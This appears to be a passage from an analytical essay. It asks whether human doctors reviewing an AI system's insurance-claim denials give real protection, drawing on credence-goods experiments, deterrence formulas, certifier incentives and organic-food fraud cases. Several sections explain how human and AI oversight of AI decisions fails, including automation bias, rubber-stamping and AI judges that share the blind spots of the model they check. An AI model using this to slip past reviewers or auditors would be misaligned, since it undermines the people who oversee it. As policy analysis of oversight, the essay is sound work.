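Even if the insurer's doctors read every file, they may not improve the decisions. In the survey by Vaccaro and colleagues, combining people with AI brought gains where the AI did not outperform the human, and losses where it did. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a better model may lead to a worse joint result.

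Human review that reduces errors under one system can add errors under a more accurate one. Suppose 5 of every 100 denials that an insurer's system proposes are wrong. A doctor reviewing them catches 3 of the 5 but also reverses 2 percent of the 95 correct denials, or 1.9 on average. She leaves 2 mistakes and adds 1.9, so the total falls from 5 to 3.9. Then the insurer buys a system that is wrong only once in 100. If she still catches 60 percent of the errors and reverses 2 percent of the correct denials, she leaves 0.4 mistakes and adds about 2, so the total rises from 1 to about 2.4.

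This sum gives a needless payment the same weight as a wrongful refusal, though a patient would consider the refusal worse. Because the doctor sees only proposed denials, she can't create a wrongful refusal, and even with the better system she cuts them from 1 to 0.4 per 100. An insurer could therefore have a good reason to keep a review that lowers its overall accuracy, provided it admits the purpose is to protect patients. The same defence would not work if doctors could also overturn approvals.

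The calculation also assumes that the doctor's performance stays the same as the system improves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that it may get worse. One cause is automation bias. Another is anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. This is why the rewritten version of the insurer's claim has doctors record a decision first. People who must approve a long series of AI actions also tend to stop paying close attention. Reviewers take shortcuts too. Experienced programmers have treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and some users have taken the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

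The more accurate the system, the less practice a reviewer gets at catching its errors. A doctor reviewing ten files an hour will see a wrong denial every two hours on average if the system errs 5 times in 100. If it errs once in 1,000, she'll see one every 100 hours, or about every two and a half working weeks. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the resulting gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified. The gap grows with every satisfactory use, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it. They describe this mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs.

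*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is also a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and chatbot users, who differ from doctors reading claims. It gives a certifier good reason to test whether reviewers notice errors, but it doesn't estimate how many errors the insurer's doctors would miss.

Text from language models may be harder to review than a score because it can include arguments for its own conclusion. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 policing paper by Relins and Birks, cites three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants. Changes to a model's training or instructions that made it more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. The experiments measured persuasion rather than professional review, so they don't show that a police officer or a doctor would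 be fooled, but they suggest that a reviewer shouldn't treat a denial as more likely to be right because it is well argued.

### Whom an oversight rule protects

A law that requires human reviewers might do harm if those reviewers often fail. Green makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which Wilson and colleagues quote. Such laws assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green finds no empirical evidence that they can. Green argues that the reviewer therefore gives the public little protection, but lets the agency deflect criticism of a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility when it causes harm. In Green's view, an oversight rule helps to "legitimize" systems that an agency might otherwise struggle to defend.

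Cigna is a private company, but its defence in court followed this pattern. It argued that it had complied because doctors used PxDx. A doctor's signature on each letter made the refusals look like medical decisions.

The history of PxDx also provides the best evidence against a sweeping version of Green's argument. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial passed through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. For small claims, Muney said, it was cheaper for Cigna to pay. Requiring medical review therefore protected patients, including many whose claims no doctor ever considered, because it made denials expensive. PxDx removed most of that expense while still requiring a doctor's signature. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test for nerve damage without review. It estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would let it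 refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

A rule can therefore restrain a company by demanding costly, genuine review, but one that a signature satisfies does little except lend the result some authority. The California law also gave patients grounds to sue when they suspected that the review was a formality. Green's objection seems right about oversight that nobody verifies, but it is weaker against oversight with a credible check. Such a check would have to show both that reviewers spend enough time and that they catch errors.

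### Doing the work twice

Relins and Birks raise a more basic objection, which would apply even to diligent reviewers. They begin with narrow AI, which is built for one task, such as estimating the chance that someone will reoffend. Its output is a score, and its developers can measure its error rate. A police officer contributes something else, such as knowledge of the person's circumstances, and decides whether the score makes sense in context, without having to repeat the calculation.

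General-purpose AI, such as a language model asked to summarise a case, produces the analysis that the officer would otherwise have written. To find a mistake in it, she must either already know the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the system, or work it out herself, which repeats the job the system was supposed to take over. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can have the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

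PxDx complicates the contrast between the two kinds of AI. A narrow system makes useful review possible, but a company can still withhold the information reviewers need. PxDx was very narrow, and the doctors reviewing its output should have been able to supply the missing context. But two former Cigna doctors said the claims routed for denial lacked even basic information about the patient.

The argument about repeated work is strongest where checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, but checking often takes far less. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by multiplying them. Likewise, a lawyer can spend days on a brief, while a colleague can confirm in minutes that a cited case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filers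 to verify that their authorities exist and are accurately cited. A lawyer could use AI, obey that rule and still save most of the time the brief would have taken, so the dilemma doesn't hold for this part of the job.

Checking a whole brief takes more work than confirming that the cited cases exist. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon that Vaquill describes, lawyers removed the invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court held that this did not correct the brief. A reviewer has to read a real case to confirm that it supports the argument, and redo a good part of the research to confirm that the brief hasn't left out an important case on the other side.

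Software has a similar problem. Automatic tests can check code in seconds, but they cover only what their designers thought to specify. Relins and Birks cite work by Rein (2025) in which AI-written code passed such tests and was frequently still unfit for use.

The insurer could speed up some of its doctors' work in the same way by requiring the AI system to quote the policy term and the page of the medical file behind each proposed denial. A doctor could then confirm in perhaps a minute that both quotations are accurate, and an auditor could repeat the check. Many simple exclusions would need little more. But if the question is whether a treatment was medically necessary, an accurate quotation from page 3 doesn't rule out a letter on page 40 in which a specialist explains why the usual treatment would be dangerous. The doctor has to read the file to find that letter, so the review takes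 six minutes again.

Even then, the AI system could save the insurer a lot of work. Suppose the insurer receives a million claims a year, and the system pays 900,000 of them and proposes to deny the other 100,000. Doctors who review every proposed denial from scratch still read only a tenth of the claims. If the system wrongly pays some of the 900,000, the insurer loses money, but no patient is deprived of a payment. Relins and Birks's argument is therefore compatible with automation that sorts cases and sends the harmful decisions to people. The argument is much harder to answer when a company claims to have saved most of the doctors' time on the denials themselves, because doctors can't properly review difficult cases without that time.

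## When a false claim pays

The hypothetical insurer saves $750,000 a year if its doctors sign denials without reading them. Some managers would refuse the money on principle, and others would take it unless cheating cost them more than it saved. Economists have studied this temptation in mechanics, doctors and other sellers who know more than their customers, and have tested their theories in experiments with real money.

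### Three ways to cheat

In the model Dulleck and Kerschbamer use, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and can't tell which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes either. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the customer decides whether to go in. If she does, she has to accept what the seller recommends. The seller then diagnoses the problem, provides one of the treatments and charges one of the two prices.

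A dishonest seller can cheat a customer in three ways. Undertreatment means giving the cheap treatment to someone with a major problem, who pays and still has the problem. Overtreatment means giving the expensive treatment to someone who needed only the cheap one. Overcharging means providing the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

The model has two safeguards. Liability requires the seller to fix the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment she received, which rules out overcharging. Neither safeguard forbids overtreatment, but a seller who can overcharge has no reason to overtreat. A mechanic who can bill for a new engine after a small adjustment won't spend the money to fit one.

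In theory, either safeguard is enough. The numbers Dulleck and colleagues chose for their 2011 experiment show why. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Half the customers had a major problem. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the customer, and anyone who stayed out of the market received 1.6.

With neither safeguard, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The customer then has an even chance of gaining 10 points, so the highest whole-number price she will pay is 3. At that price the seller earns 1 point, less than the 1.6 points from not trading, so nobody trades.

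With liability, the seller still charges everyone the higher price but has to solve every problem. Customers will pay up to 8 and the treatments cost 4 on average, so the seller earns 4.

With verifiability, the seller can post prices of 6 and 10. Each treatment then earns a profit of 4, so the seller gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. A customer who understands this can trust the recommendation, and she comes in because she will pay 8 on average for something worth 10.

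### What the students did

The experiment had 936 participants, all students, who played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. Dulleck and colleagues switched four features on and off in every combination, making 16 conditions: liability, verifiability, reputation (customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before) and competition (customers could choose among the four sellers). The results for the four conditions without reputation or competition were as follows.

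| | Neither safeguard | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Undertreatment of major problems | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Efficiency here is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved, counting only gains beyond what they could get by staying out. Liability greatly increased efficiency, but verifiability did not improve it.

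Contrary to the theory's prediction, the market with no safeguards did not collapse, partly because 27 percent of its sellers served every customer properly in all 16 rounds. But customers averaged 1 point a round, less than the 1.6 they would have received by refusing to trade.

When neither safeguard applied, reputation made customers more trusting, raising trade from 45 to 63 percent, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56 percent. Customers in the experiment knew only their own history with a seller, so public reviews might have done more. But *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a later experiment that did publish sellers' past behaviour, and this did not reliably reduce fraud either.

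Competition cut prices by about two points and brought in more customers, but it did not make sellers honest. With competition as the only safeguard, undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 percent, although the increase was not statistically significant, and efficiency was only 13 percent. Efficiency reached 92 percent when competition was combined with liability. The best market without liability had verifiability, reputation and competition together, and its efficiency was 46 percent. If policyholders can compare premiums but not reviews, competition between insurers will probably likewise reward the company that spends less on doctors.

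### Why seeing the treatment did not help

Verifiability was supposed to work through prices that made both treatments equally profitable, but sellers posted such prices only about 4 percent of the time. The most popular pair, 6 and 8, looks fair because an honest seller and the customer would each gain 4 points for a minor problem and 2 for a major one. But a seller who gave the cheap treatment to a customer with a major problem earned 4 instead of 2, and the customer lost 6. About 95 percent of the price pairs under verifiability rewarded undertreatment in this way.

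Equal profits didn't guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earned 2 points from either treatment. A customer with a minor problem would keep 6 points after the cheap treatment but only 2 after the expensive one. A seller who resented earning less than the customer could therefore close the gap by overtreating, without losing any points. Sellers who posted equal-profit prices overtreated in 40 percent of the cases where they could.

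In a follow-up test by the same researchers, fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved like the purely selfish seller of the standard theory, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. Some were kinder and some more spiteful. When prices are set so that a seller earns the same from helping or harming a customer, the choice depends on how the seller feels about that customer. Liability worked better because it prevented both kind and spiteful sellers from making the most harmful choice.

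The result also counts against the advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that this can't be an effective remedy, and note the irony that two of them had recommended something similar in earlier theoretical work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

For two reasons, the experiment doesn't support the conclusion that human review needs liability and that evidence about the process is a waste of time.

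Liability was perfectly enforced in the laboratory because the computer program removed the option of undertreating, so no customer had to gather evidence, hire a lawyer or wait for a judgment. Customers also learned from their payoffs whether the seller had solved their problem. A policyholder gets no comparable information from a denial letter. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer warn that liability is hard to enforce even for ordinary repairs and treatments, because a patient may stay ill after excellent care and a repaired car may break down for an unrelated reason. The 84 percent therefore measures what a perfectly enforced duty can achieve. A law that requires doctors to read files has no such effect until somebody can find out whether they did.

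The experiment's poor result for verifiability doesn't fully apply here either. Its customers could see what they received but didn't know what they needed. Readers who want a human-written novel know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, and reliable evidence of who wrote it would solve that problem. When a claim is about a hidden process, undertreatment and overcharging are also the same act: the insurer promises a genuine review, has a doctor rubber-stamp the denial and keeps the money a real review would have cost. Proof of what the doctor did would expose both. It would not tell a patient how much review her file needed, and the experiment's result still applies to that question.

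An older experiment, *Environmental Labeling and Incomplete Consumer Information in Laboratory Markets* (Cason and Gangadharan, 1999), is closer to this problem. It let sellers offer "clean" goods that buyers couldn't recognise before paying. Seller reputations and unverified claims sometimes increased the number of clean goods, but the only reliable remedy was an outside body that charged a fee to verify the claims. Buyers in those markets discovered the quality after purchase, so reputations could rest on more information there than they would with denial letters.

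Studies outside the laboratory suggest that sellers improve mainly what customers can see. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe undercover visits to garages in which the customer sometimes claimed to be new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and sometimes claimed to be leaving. The prospect of repeat business lowered the average diagnosis fee by about 37 percent but had no detectable effect on the repairs, more than half of which were unnecessary. An insurer under pressure could similarly answer letters faster and more politely without giving its doctors any more time.

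Language models have not changed the main result. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran one-round versions of the market with people and models as sellers and customers. Liability again raised efficiency in the all-human markets, and verifiability did not. When models played both roles without liability, there was no trade. Human sellers could also delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective, such as maximising their own profit or the total gains. Showing customers that objective raised efficiency sharply, even without any safeguard, but the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed objective was the real one. If the insurer announced that its AI system put patients first, policyholders couldn't check that claim either.

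### The price of honesty

Since nobody can simply delete the insurer's option to cheat, a certifier has to make cheating unprofitable. Let *S* be what the insurer saves by rubber-stamping, *a* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit detects the cheating, and *F* the penalty. A cheating insurer gains *S* for certain and expects to lose *a* × *d* × *F*. If it cares only about money and is neutral about risk, honesty pays when

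*a* × *d* × *F* > *S*.

With *S* at $750,000, the penalty has to exceed the following amounts.

| | Audit detects cheating 10% of the time | Audit detects cheating 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Audit every year | $7.5 million | $937,500 |
| Audit in a random one year out of five | $37.5 million | $4,687,500 |

An insurer that cheats every year until an auditor catches it, with a 10 percent chance each year, will last ten years on average and save $7.5 million. The $7.5 million penalty therefore matches the average total saving, though it is ten times the saving from a single year. A regulator that merely makes a company pay back one year's saving will deter very little, because the company loses nothing by trying.

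This reasoning is standard in the economics of law enforcement. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, traces it to Becker (1968) and Polinsky and Shavell (2000), in which the best penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. That formula uses the harm to others, whereas the table uses the insurer's saving. If wrongful denials cost patients $3 million a year, the harm-based penalty would be four times the table's, though the table's is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

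One difficulty with saving money by auditing rarely and threatening ruinous penalties is that audits can also find against honest companies. Suppose this happens to an honest insurer with probability *e* per audit. Honesty then has an expected cost too, and the condition for deterring false claims becomes *a* × (*d* − *e*) × *F* > *S*. With annual audits, 80 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, the penalty need only rise to $1 million. With 10 percent detection and the same false alarms, it rises to $15 million, and an honest insurer can expect to lose $750,000 a year to mistaken penalties, as much as it would have saved by cheating. No penalty can deter cheating if audits find against honest and dishonest insurers equally often.

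Large penalties also have limits. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, describes two that apply to contracts between experts and their clients. The first is that a company with $5 million can't pay $37.5 million, so raising a penalty beyond its assets adds no deterrence. The second is that American courts, by Bauer's estimate, will enforce an agreed penalty only up to roughly the size of the actual loss, though English courts have allowed more. A private certifier that catches one cheat in ten may therefore be unable to write a large enough penalty into its contract. Regulators can impose much larger penalties, as Uber's Dutch fine shows, but they too are limited by what a company owns. These limits make a strong case for spending money on detection first.

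The detection rate may also be lowest in the cases that matter most. Bauer cites research by Goel and colleagues (2025) in which AI models used as judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. If the auditor checks denials with an AI model similar to the insurer's, both models may miss the same errors. An auditor who estimates the detection rate from easy test cases would then overestimate it and set the penalty too low.

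### Do sellers do the sum?

The formula assumes that sellers calculate whether a false claim pays. Dini tested this in *Fool Me if You Want* with claims about how real products, such as chocolate and toothpaste, had been made. Students in Bologna played sellers, who each received a "green" or conventional product and could claim it was green, which raised the price. Buyers couldn't tell the difference, even after taking the product home. An inspector checked claims with a probability of either 1 or 50 percent, and a seller caught lying lost the higher price and paid a €0.60 fine.

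If *G* is the extra revenue a seller expects from the claim, *D* the small cost of making it and *f* the fine, lying stops being profitable once the probability of detection reaches (*G* − *D*) / (*G* + *f*). The 1 percent detection rate was well below this threshold and the 50 percent rate was above it, so purely selfish sellers should always have lied at the lower rate and never at the higher one. Sellers of conventional products actually lied 62.6 percent of the time at the lower rate and 38.2 percent at the higher one.

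Enforcement clearly helped, but some sellers lied even past the threshold, when the odds were against them. About a fifth of the sellers gave ethics as their main motive, and they lied less. Lying was more common among sellers who expected strong demand for green products. A large insurer has more at stake than a student and employs people to do such calculations, so it may follow the formula more closely. It may also overestimate its chances of getting away with a false claim. A certifier would be wise to set the penalty well above the minimum.

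Field evidence also indicates that sellers respond to how closely they expect someone to check. In an Austrian study described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, computer repair shops charged about €70 on average, and over 80 percent more when they learned that an insurer would pay. The shops explained that insured customers worry less about cost.

Dini's buyers did little to punish lying. They bought 43.4 percent of the products with green claims when inspections were rare and 44 percent when inspections were frequent, although they guessed fairly accurately which sellers had reason to lie. Honest sellers therefore can't count on customers to reward them. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of competing AI providers, in which certificates are always truthful but only some users understand them. If too few users understand them, no provider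 pays for the better system, even when society would gain from having one. Liability doesn't depend on users understanding certificates, because it directly raises the cost of poor quality.

### When the seller pays the certifier

A certifier is another business with its own reasons to cheat, and even an honest one may reveal little. In Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999), a certifier with no competitors profits most by disclosing only whether a seller meets a minimum standard. Once most sellers have the certificate, buyers suspect any seller without it, so sellers pay to avoid suspicion even though the certificate reveals almost nothing about their quality. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), Albano and Lizzeri let sellers choose their quality and find that a certifier raises it, but not to the level it would reach if buyers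 were fully informed.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, get nearly the opposite result, largely because they assume that credit raters can lie at some risk to their reputation, whereas Lizzeri assumes that certifiers commit to a disclosure rule and keep to it.

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, companies that sold complex mortgage investments paid for their ratings. One analyst at a rating agency wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In a model of this market, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it publishes the rating. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others trust the ratings.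 In the model, the agency inflates a rating when the fee it can earn from the trusting investors' money exceeds the expected damage to its reputation if the investment fails.

Bolton and colleagues find that two raters are worse than one for a broad range of assumptions. A second rater should give investors more information, but it also lets the issuer collect two opinions and buy only the favourable one. They also find that ratings are more inflated in booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose the rater. Certifiers of human review would face even less risk of exposure, because a bad investment eventually defaults but a rubber-stamped denial may never be discovered.

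Shopping around makes an insurer more likely to get a clean certificate it doesn't deserve, even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier detects rubber-stamping 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and the insurer can hide any report it dislikes. With two certifiers, its chance of getting at least one clean certificate rises from 20 to 36 percent. With five, it reaches 67 percent. The insurer is then exposed only if all five detect the rubber-stamping, so the necessary penalty rises from $937,500 to about $2.3 million.

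If certifiers can also choose their standards, the lenient ones have an advantage. Suppose one label requires genuine reviews, which cost an insurer $800,000 a year, and another accepts a log of clicks, which costs $50,000. If policyholders can't tell the labels apart, both bring in the same business and insurers will choose the cheaper one. The strict certifier must then relax its standard or lose its clients, just as the owners of good cars withdraw from Akerlof's market. The strict certifier can survive if enough buyers, or one large buyer such as an employer choosing a health plan, learn the difference and insist on its label.

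Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, which removes the rater's reason to flatter them. An issuer could still hide a bad rating and try another rater, so raters must also disclose every rating they produce. A rater paid in advance may do careless work, so somebody has to supervise its methods. For the insurer, this would mean paying for the audit in advance and having failed audits appear in a public register.

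A certifier paid in advance still hopes for next year's contract. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, addressed this problem by changing who chose and paid the auditors. The deterrence condition also applies here. If an honest refusal would cost a certifier a $50,000 client, and a supervisor detects 5 percent of false certificates, the certifier must stand to lose more than $1 million if caught issuing one.

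## How fraud passed organic certification and what changed

Organic farmers in the United States have chosen and paid the certifiers who inspect them since national rules took effect in October 2002. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2023) calls organic products credence goods when explaining its new enforcement rule. Prosecutors and government auditors have documented several large organic frauds in enough detail to show which checks failed, and some of those checks closely resemble checks on the insurer's doctors.

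### How a farm becomes organic

A farmer who wants to sell organic corn writes a plan describing how she will grow it and what records she will keep. She also has to show that the field has gone three years without prohibited chemicals. Then she hires a certifier, either a private company or a government agency. The certifier reviews the plan, sends an inspector and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. An inspector must return at least once every calendar year.

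USDA's National Organic Program accredits nearly 80 certifiers, audits their work and can suspend or revoke their accreditation. There were 47,566 certified operations in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025). When someone complains about an operation, USDA typically refers the case to the certifier that approved it. That certifier, which the operation pays, then has to find out whether its own approval was a mistake.

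An organic certificate covers a farm or a business, not a load of grain, so a buyer who checks it can confirm that the seller is allowed to grow organic corn but not that a particular load is organic.

### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain trader from Chillicothe, Missouri, had fields that were certified organic. Between 2010 and 2017 he sold at least $142,433,475 of grain, much of it through a brokerage he owned in Iowa. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa, puts the total at more than 11.5 million bushels, over 90 percent of it falsely marketed as organic. Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle, so thousands of people paid extra for meat falsely sold as organic.

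Constant told customers that the grain came from his certified fields. He admitted that he had bought some of it from other growers, that some of the certified fields had been sprayed with unauthorised chemicals, and that some loads mixed organic and non-organic grain. He also got false paperwork past his certifier. Another Chillicothe man later pleaded guilty to signing a document stating that he owned or farmed certain land and that it had been free of synthetic chemicals for three years. Constant co-signed the document when he applied to have the land certified, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Missouri man pleads guilty in huge organic fraud scheme* (2021).

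The first known warning came in 2007, ten years before the government acted, when a soybean processor called Nevada Soy received a railcar of Constant's "organic" beans. Organic crops can't be genetically modified, but one sample tested 20 percent genetically modified, according to Roseboro (2020), *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*. Constant denied wrongdoing. The processor lost $100,000 and complained to its certifier, the state of Nevada, whose investigation came to nothing. The processor's co-owner said he never heard from USDA, according to the Associated Press' *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), which carries a Kansas City Star investigation.

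USDA's inspector general mentions several complaints that other customers made to the National Organic Program between 2007 and 2014, after their tests indicated modified grain (USDA OIG, 2021). These complaints are hard to reconcile with the Star's account that Constant learned from the 2007 incident never to pass off modified grain again. Either way, the program had reason to look into him years before it did. Food Safety News (2010) reported that a 2010 audit found the program took as long as 32 months to resolve some significant problems and did not know the status of several formal complaints.

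The criminal investigation finally began when a competitor reported that Constant was selling too much grain at too low a price. Federal agents searched Constant's house in June 2017, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2018. In August 2019 a judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $128 million. He died by suicide three days later. Four other farmers received sentences of between 3 and 24 months.

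### The sum that would have caught him

Constant did not have enough organic land to grow what he sold. In 2016 his sales equaled about 7 percent of all comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8 percent of the organic soybeans. Over the whole scheme he sold roughly 1.5 million bushels a year. If an acre of organic corn yields 120 bushels, growing that much corn takes 12,500 acres, and soybeans, which yield less, need more. Someone who compared his acreage with his total sales could have found the fraud from records alone.

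In 2016 an Idaho farmer went to prison for selling far more "organic" alfalfa seed than his farm could have produced.

A mass-balance check compares what a business sells with what its certified sources could have supplied. Usually, the inspector confirms that the amount the business grew or bought accounts for what it used, stored and sold. This depends on the business reporting its harvest honestly. If Constant bought 100,000 bushels of conventional corn and recorded them as his own crop, the books would still balance. They would have failed a second check, called yield analysis, which compares the recorded harvest with what the land could have produced.

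Both comparisons also need complete sales figures. Constant's former business partner came to suspect that their joint company had recorded only about a third of what Constant sold as organic in 2006. If so, an inspector who balanced that company's books would have found nothing wrong. The missing sales would have appeared only in the records of Constant's buyers.

Visiting the farm was much less useful. Maryann Kohl, who inspected Constant's fields in about 2007 or 2008, had been on a trade mission to Britain with him a few years earlier. She says that knowing him did not make her lenient, and that as far as she could tell he was doing everything right. She may well have been a careful inspector, but the fields looked organic, and inspecting them would not have revealed the corn he bought elsewhere. His certifier, Quality Assurance International, approved him for more than a decade and said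 afterwards that he had gone to "great lengths" to deceive it, but did not explain how.

However, no quantity check would have exposed the spraying, because a sprayed field yields a believable number of bushels and they do come from certified land.

### What a laboratory can show

In November 2021 the New Yorker published Ian Parker's account of the case, "The Great Organic-Food Fraud", which said that "there's no way to confirm that a crop was grown organically". Two days later the Organic Trade Association, the industry's main lobbying group, objected in *Just the Facts, Please*, which accuses Parker of treating Constant as typical when he was an exception. It argues that organic certification concerns a process, including soil quality and animal welfare, which no single test could measure, but that annual inspections, surprise visits and residue tests together confirm that a farm followed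 it. It also denies that certifiers are beholden to the farmers who pay them, arguing that a certifier known for false approvals would go out of business.

The association is right that certification can be worthwhile without a perfect test. Its point about reputation is weaker, because a certifier's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers its mistakes, and that took more than ten years in this case. The association also concedes that Parker found "one legitimate soft spot", which is checking that sales and acreage add up. Most of a $142 million fraud got through because of this weakness. The association says inspectors "should already be" doing mass-balance checks at every visit.

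Laboratory tests can give good evidence that grain isn't organic, but not that it is. A high reading on a test for genetic modification is strong evidence against a load because altered genes stay in the grain. But unmodified corn grown with ordinary fertiliser and weedkiller also passes the test. According to the Star, this was the kind of grain Constant sold after 2007.

Tests for pesticide residue have the opposite weakness. They look for the forbidden chemicals themselves, but many of these wash off or break down, so the inspector has to take the sample at the right time. A clean result says little about what happened in June. Nor does a positive result prove fraud. In 2025, raspberries from a certified Mexican grower failed a test because the farm had used the same sprayer on ordinary onion fields and had not cleaned it properly. Grain below a set limit can still be sold as organic: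 the cut-off is 5 percent of the residue that the Environmental Protection Agency tolerates in ordinary food. (AI-text detectors, which also look for traces of a process in its product, make errors in both directions.)

Certifiers now have to test at least 5 percent of their operations each year. Some did no testing before USDA issued a rule on it in 2012. The 2010 audit looked at four certifiers, responsible for about 5,000 operations in total, and found that none was testing.

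Suppose a test finds residue on a sprayed crop one time in five. A farmer who sprays every year then has a 1 percent chance of failing a test in any given year. Constant's grain was probably worth about half what he charged, so the fraud brought him and his suppliers roughly $10 million a year. By the deterrence formula used for the insurer, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make the fraud unprofitable. Constant almost certainly couldn't have paid even the $128 million. This calculation leaves out the deterrent effect of prison, but it shows how little occasional testing can do alone.

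### Soybeans that became organic on paper

On 12 November 2016 a ship brought 16,250 metric tons of soybeans from Turkey to the United States. The beans had come from Ukraine, where they had been fumigated with aluminium phosphide, which the organic rules prohibit, but they still went on sale as organic. Feedstuffs' *USDA revokes organic certification for Turkey grain exporter* names three related companies that managed the shipments: an exporter in Turkey, a firm in Dubai and another in Virginia. USDA compared the Virginia firm's documents with those the exporter had given its certifier, found that they didn't match, and revoked the exporter's certification.

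USDA later described three such cargoes of corn and soybeans, each weighing between 36 and 46 million pounds, and one matches this shipment in weight and fumigant. Records showed that all three came from uncertified producers around the Black Sea and were first sold at ordinary, non-organic prices. They were labeled organic at some point as they passed from one seller to the next. By the time investigators discovered the fumigated cargo, buyers had received about 21 million pounds of it, mostly as animal feed.

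Unlike Constant, who had too many bushels, a trader in this case never had to change the quantity. If he buys 16,250 tons of conventional beans and sells 16,250 tons as organic, he passes a mass-balance check as long as he can show the inspector an invoice with the word "organic" on it. To catch him, the inspector has to ask the previous seller what they sold him.

US ports offered little protection against fraud. USDA OIG's September 2017 audit, *National Organic Program International Trade Arrangements and Agreements*, found that USDA could not give reasonable assurance that anyone checked the documents for organic imports at the seven ports the auditors visited. Organic imports were also hard to count because only 40 of more than 21,800 US tariff codes were for organic products. The auditors also found that officials sometimes fumigated organic produce on arrival to kill pests, and that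 USDA had no system to stop importers from then selling it as organic.

USDA then increased its scrutiny of the Black Sea region. In 2018 and 2019 it compared farms' expected and actual yields, traced who was selling to whom and investigated suspicious imports. At least 180 operations there, or 60 percent, lost their certification. The region's share of the value of imported organic grain and oilseeds fell from 49 percent in 2016 to 21 percent in 2018. Some honest farms may have left because closer scrutiny cost too much, so the 60 percent is not a fraud rate. These results are still the best evidence in the organic system that checking quantities against what the land can produce works on a large scale.

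### The new rule

Congress ordered some reforms in 2018, and USDA added others. Businesses have had to comply with the resulting Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule since 19 March 2024. Its main measures correspond closely to the earlier failures.

| Measure | The gap it closes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An import certificate for every organic shipment | Ports could not tell which goods a certifier had approved, or how much | Goods that a careless or dishonest certifier approves abroad |
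| Certification of most brokers, traders and importers | Many businesses between farm and shop had no inspections | A certified trader who lies |
| Mass-balance checks at annual inspections | Sellers could sell more than they had grown or bought | Invented harvests, and products the inspector doesn't select |
| Tracing goods back to the last certified supplier | Ordinary goods could become organic between two sellers | Two sellers who agree on the same false documents |
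| Unannounced inspections of at least 5 percent of operations a year | Farmers knew when to expect the inspector | Whatever happens at the other 95 percent |

Requiring traders to be certified addresses a loophole used in South Dakota. After USDA revoked the certification of a business there that had sold $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds, the people responsible set up new brokerages, which did not need certification at the time.

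For an import certificate, the exporter's certifier enters the approved quantity in a USDA database, and the importer uses the customs system to record what arrives. A computer can then flag a shipment that has no certificate, or an importer who brings in more than the certifier approved. Certificates for farms and businesses now come from the same database. Certifiers used to issue these in more than 70 formats, which made forgery easier. USDA also publishes a list of fraudulent certificates so that buyers can avoid them. The database can't detect non-organic grain sold under a genuine certificate. Prosecutors in Minnesota charged a certified farmer in 2022 with selling over $46 million of grain in this way. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged that, after he lost his certification in 2020, a second certified farmer helped him keep selling.

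The requirement for unannounced inspections changed little for most certifiers. USDA had recommended the same 5 percent for years, and chose it because most certifiers were already doing that many. Certifiers may give up to four hours' notice. If they chose farms at random each year, a farmer would have about a 70 percent chance of going seven years, the length of Constant's scheme, without a surprise visit. Certifiers can improve on this by choosing risky farms, but a farmer with Constant's reputation might not have looked risky.

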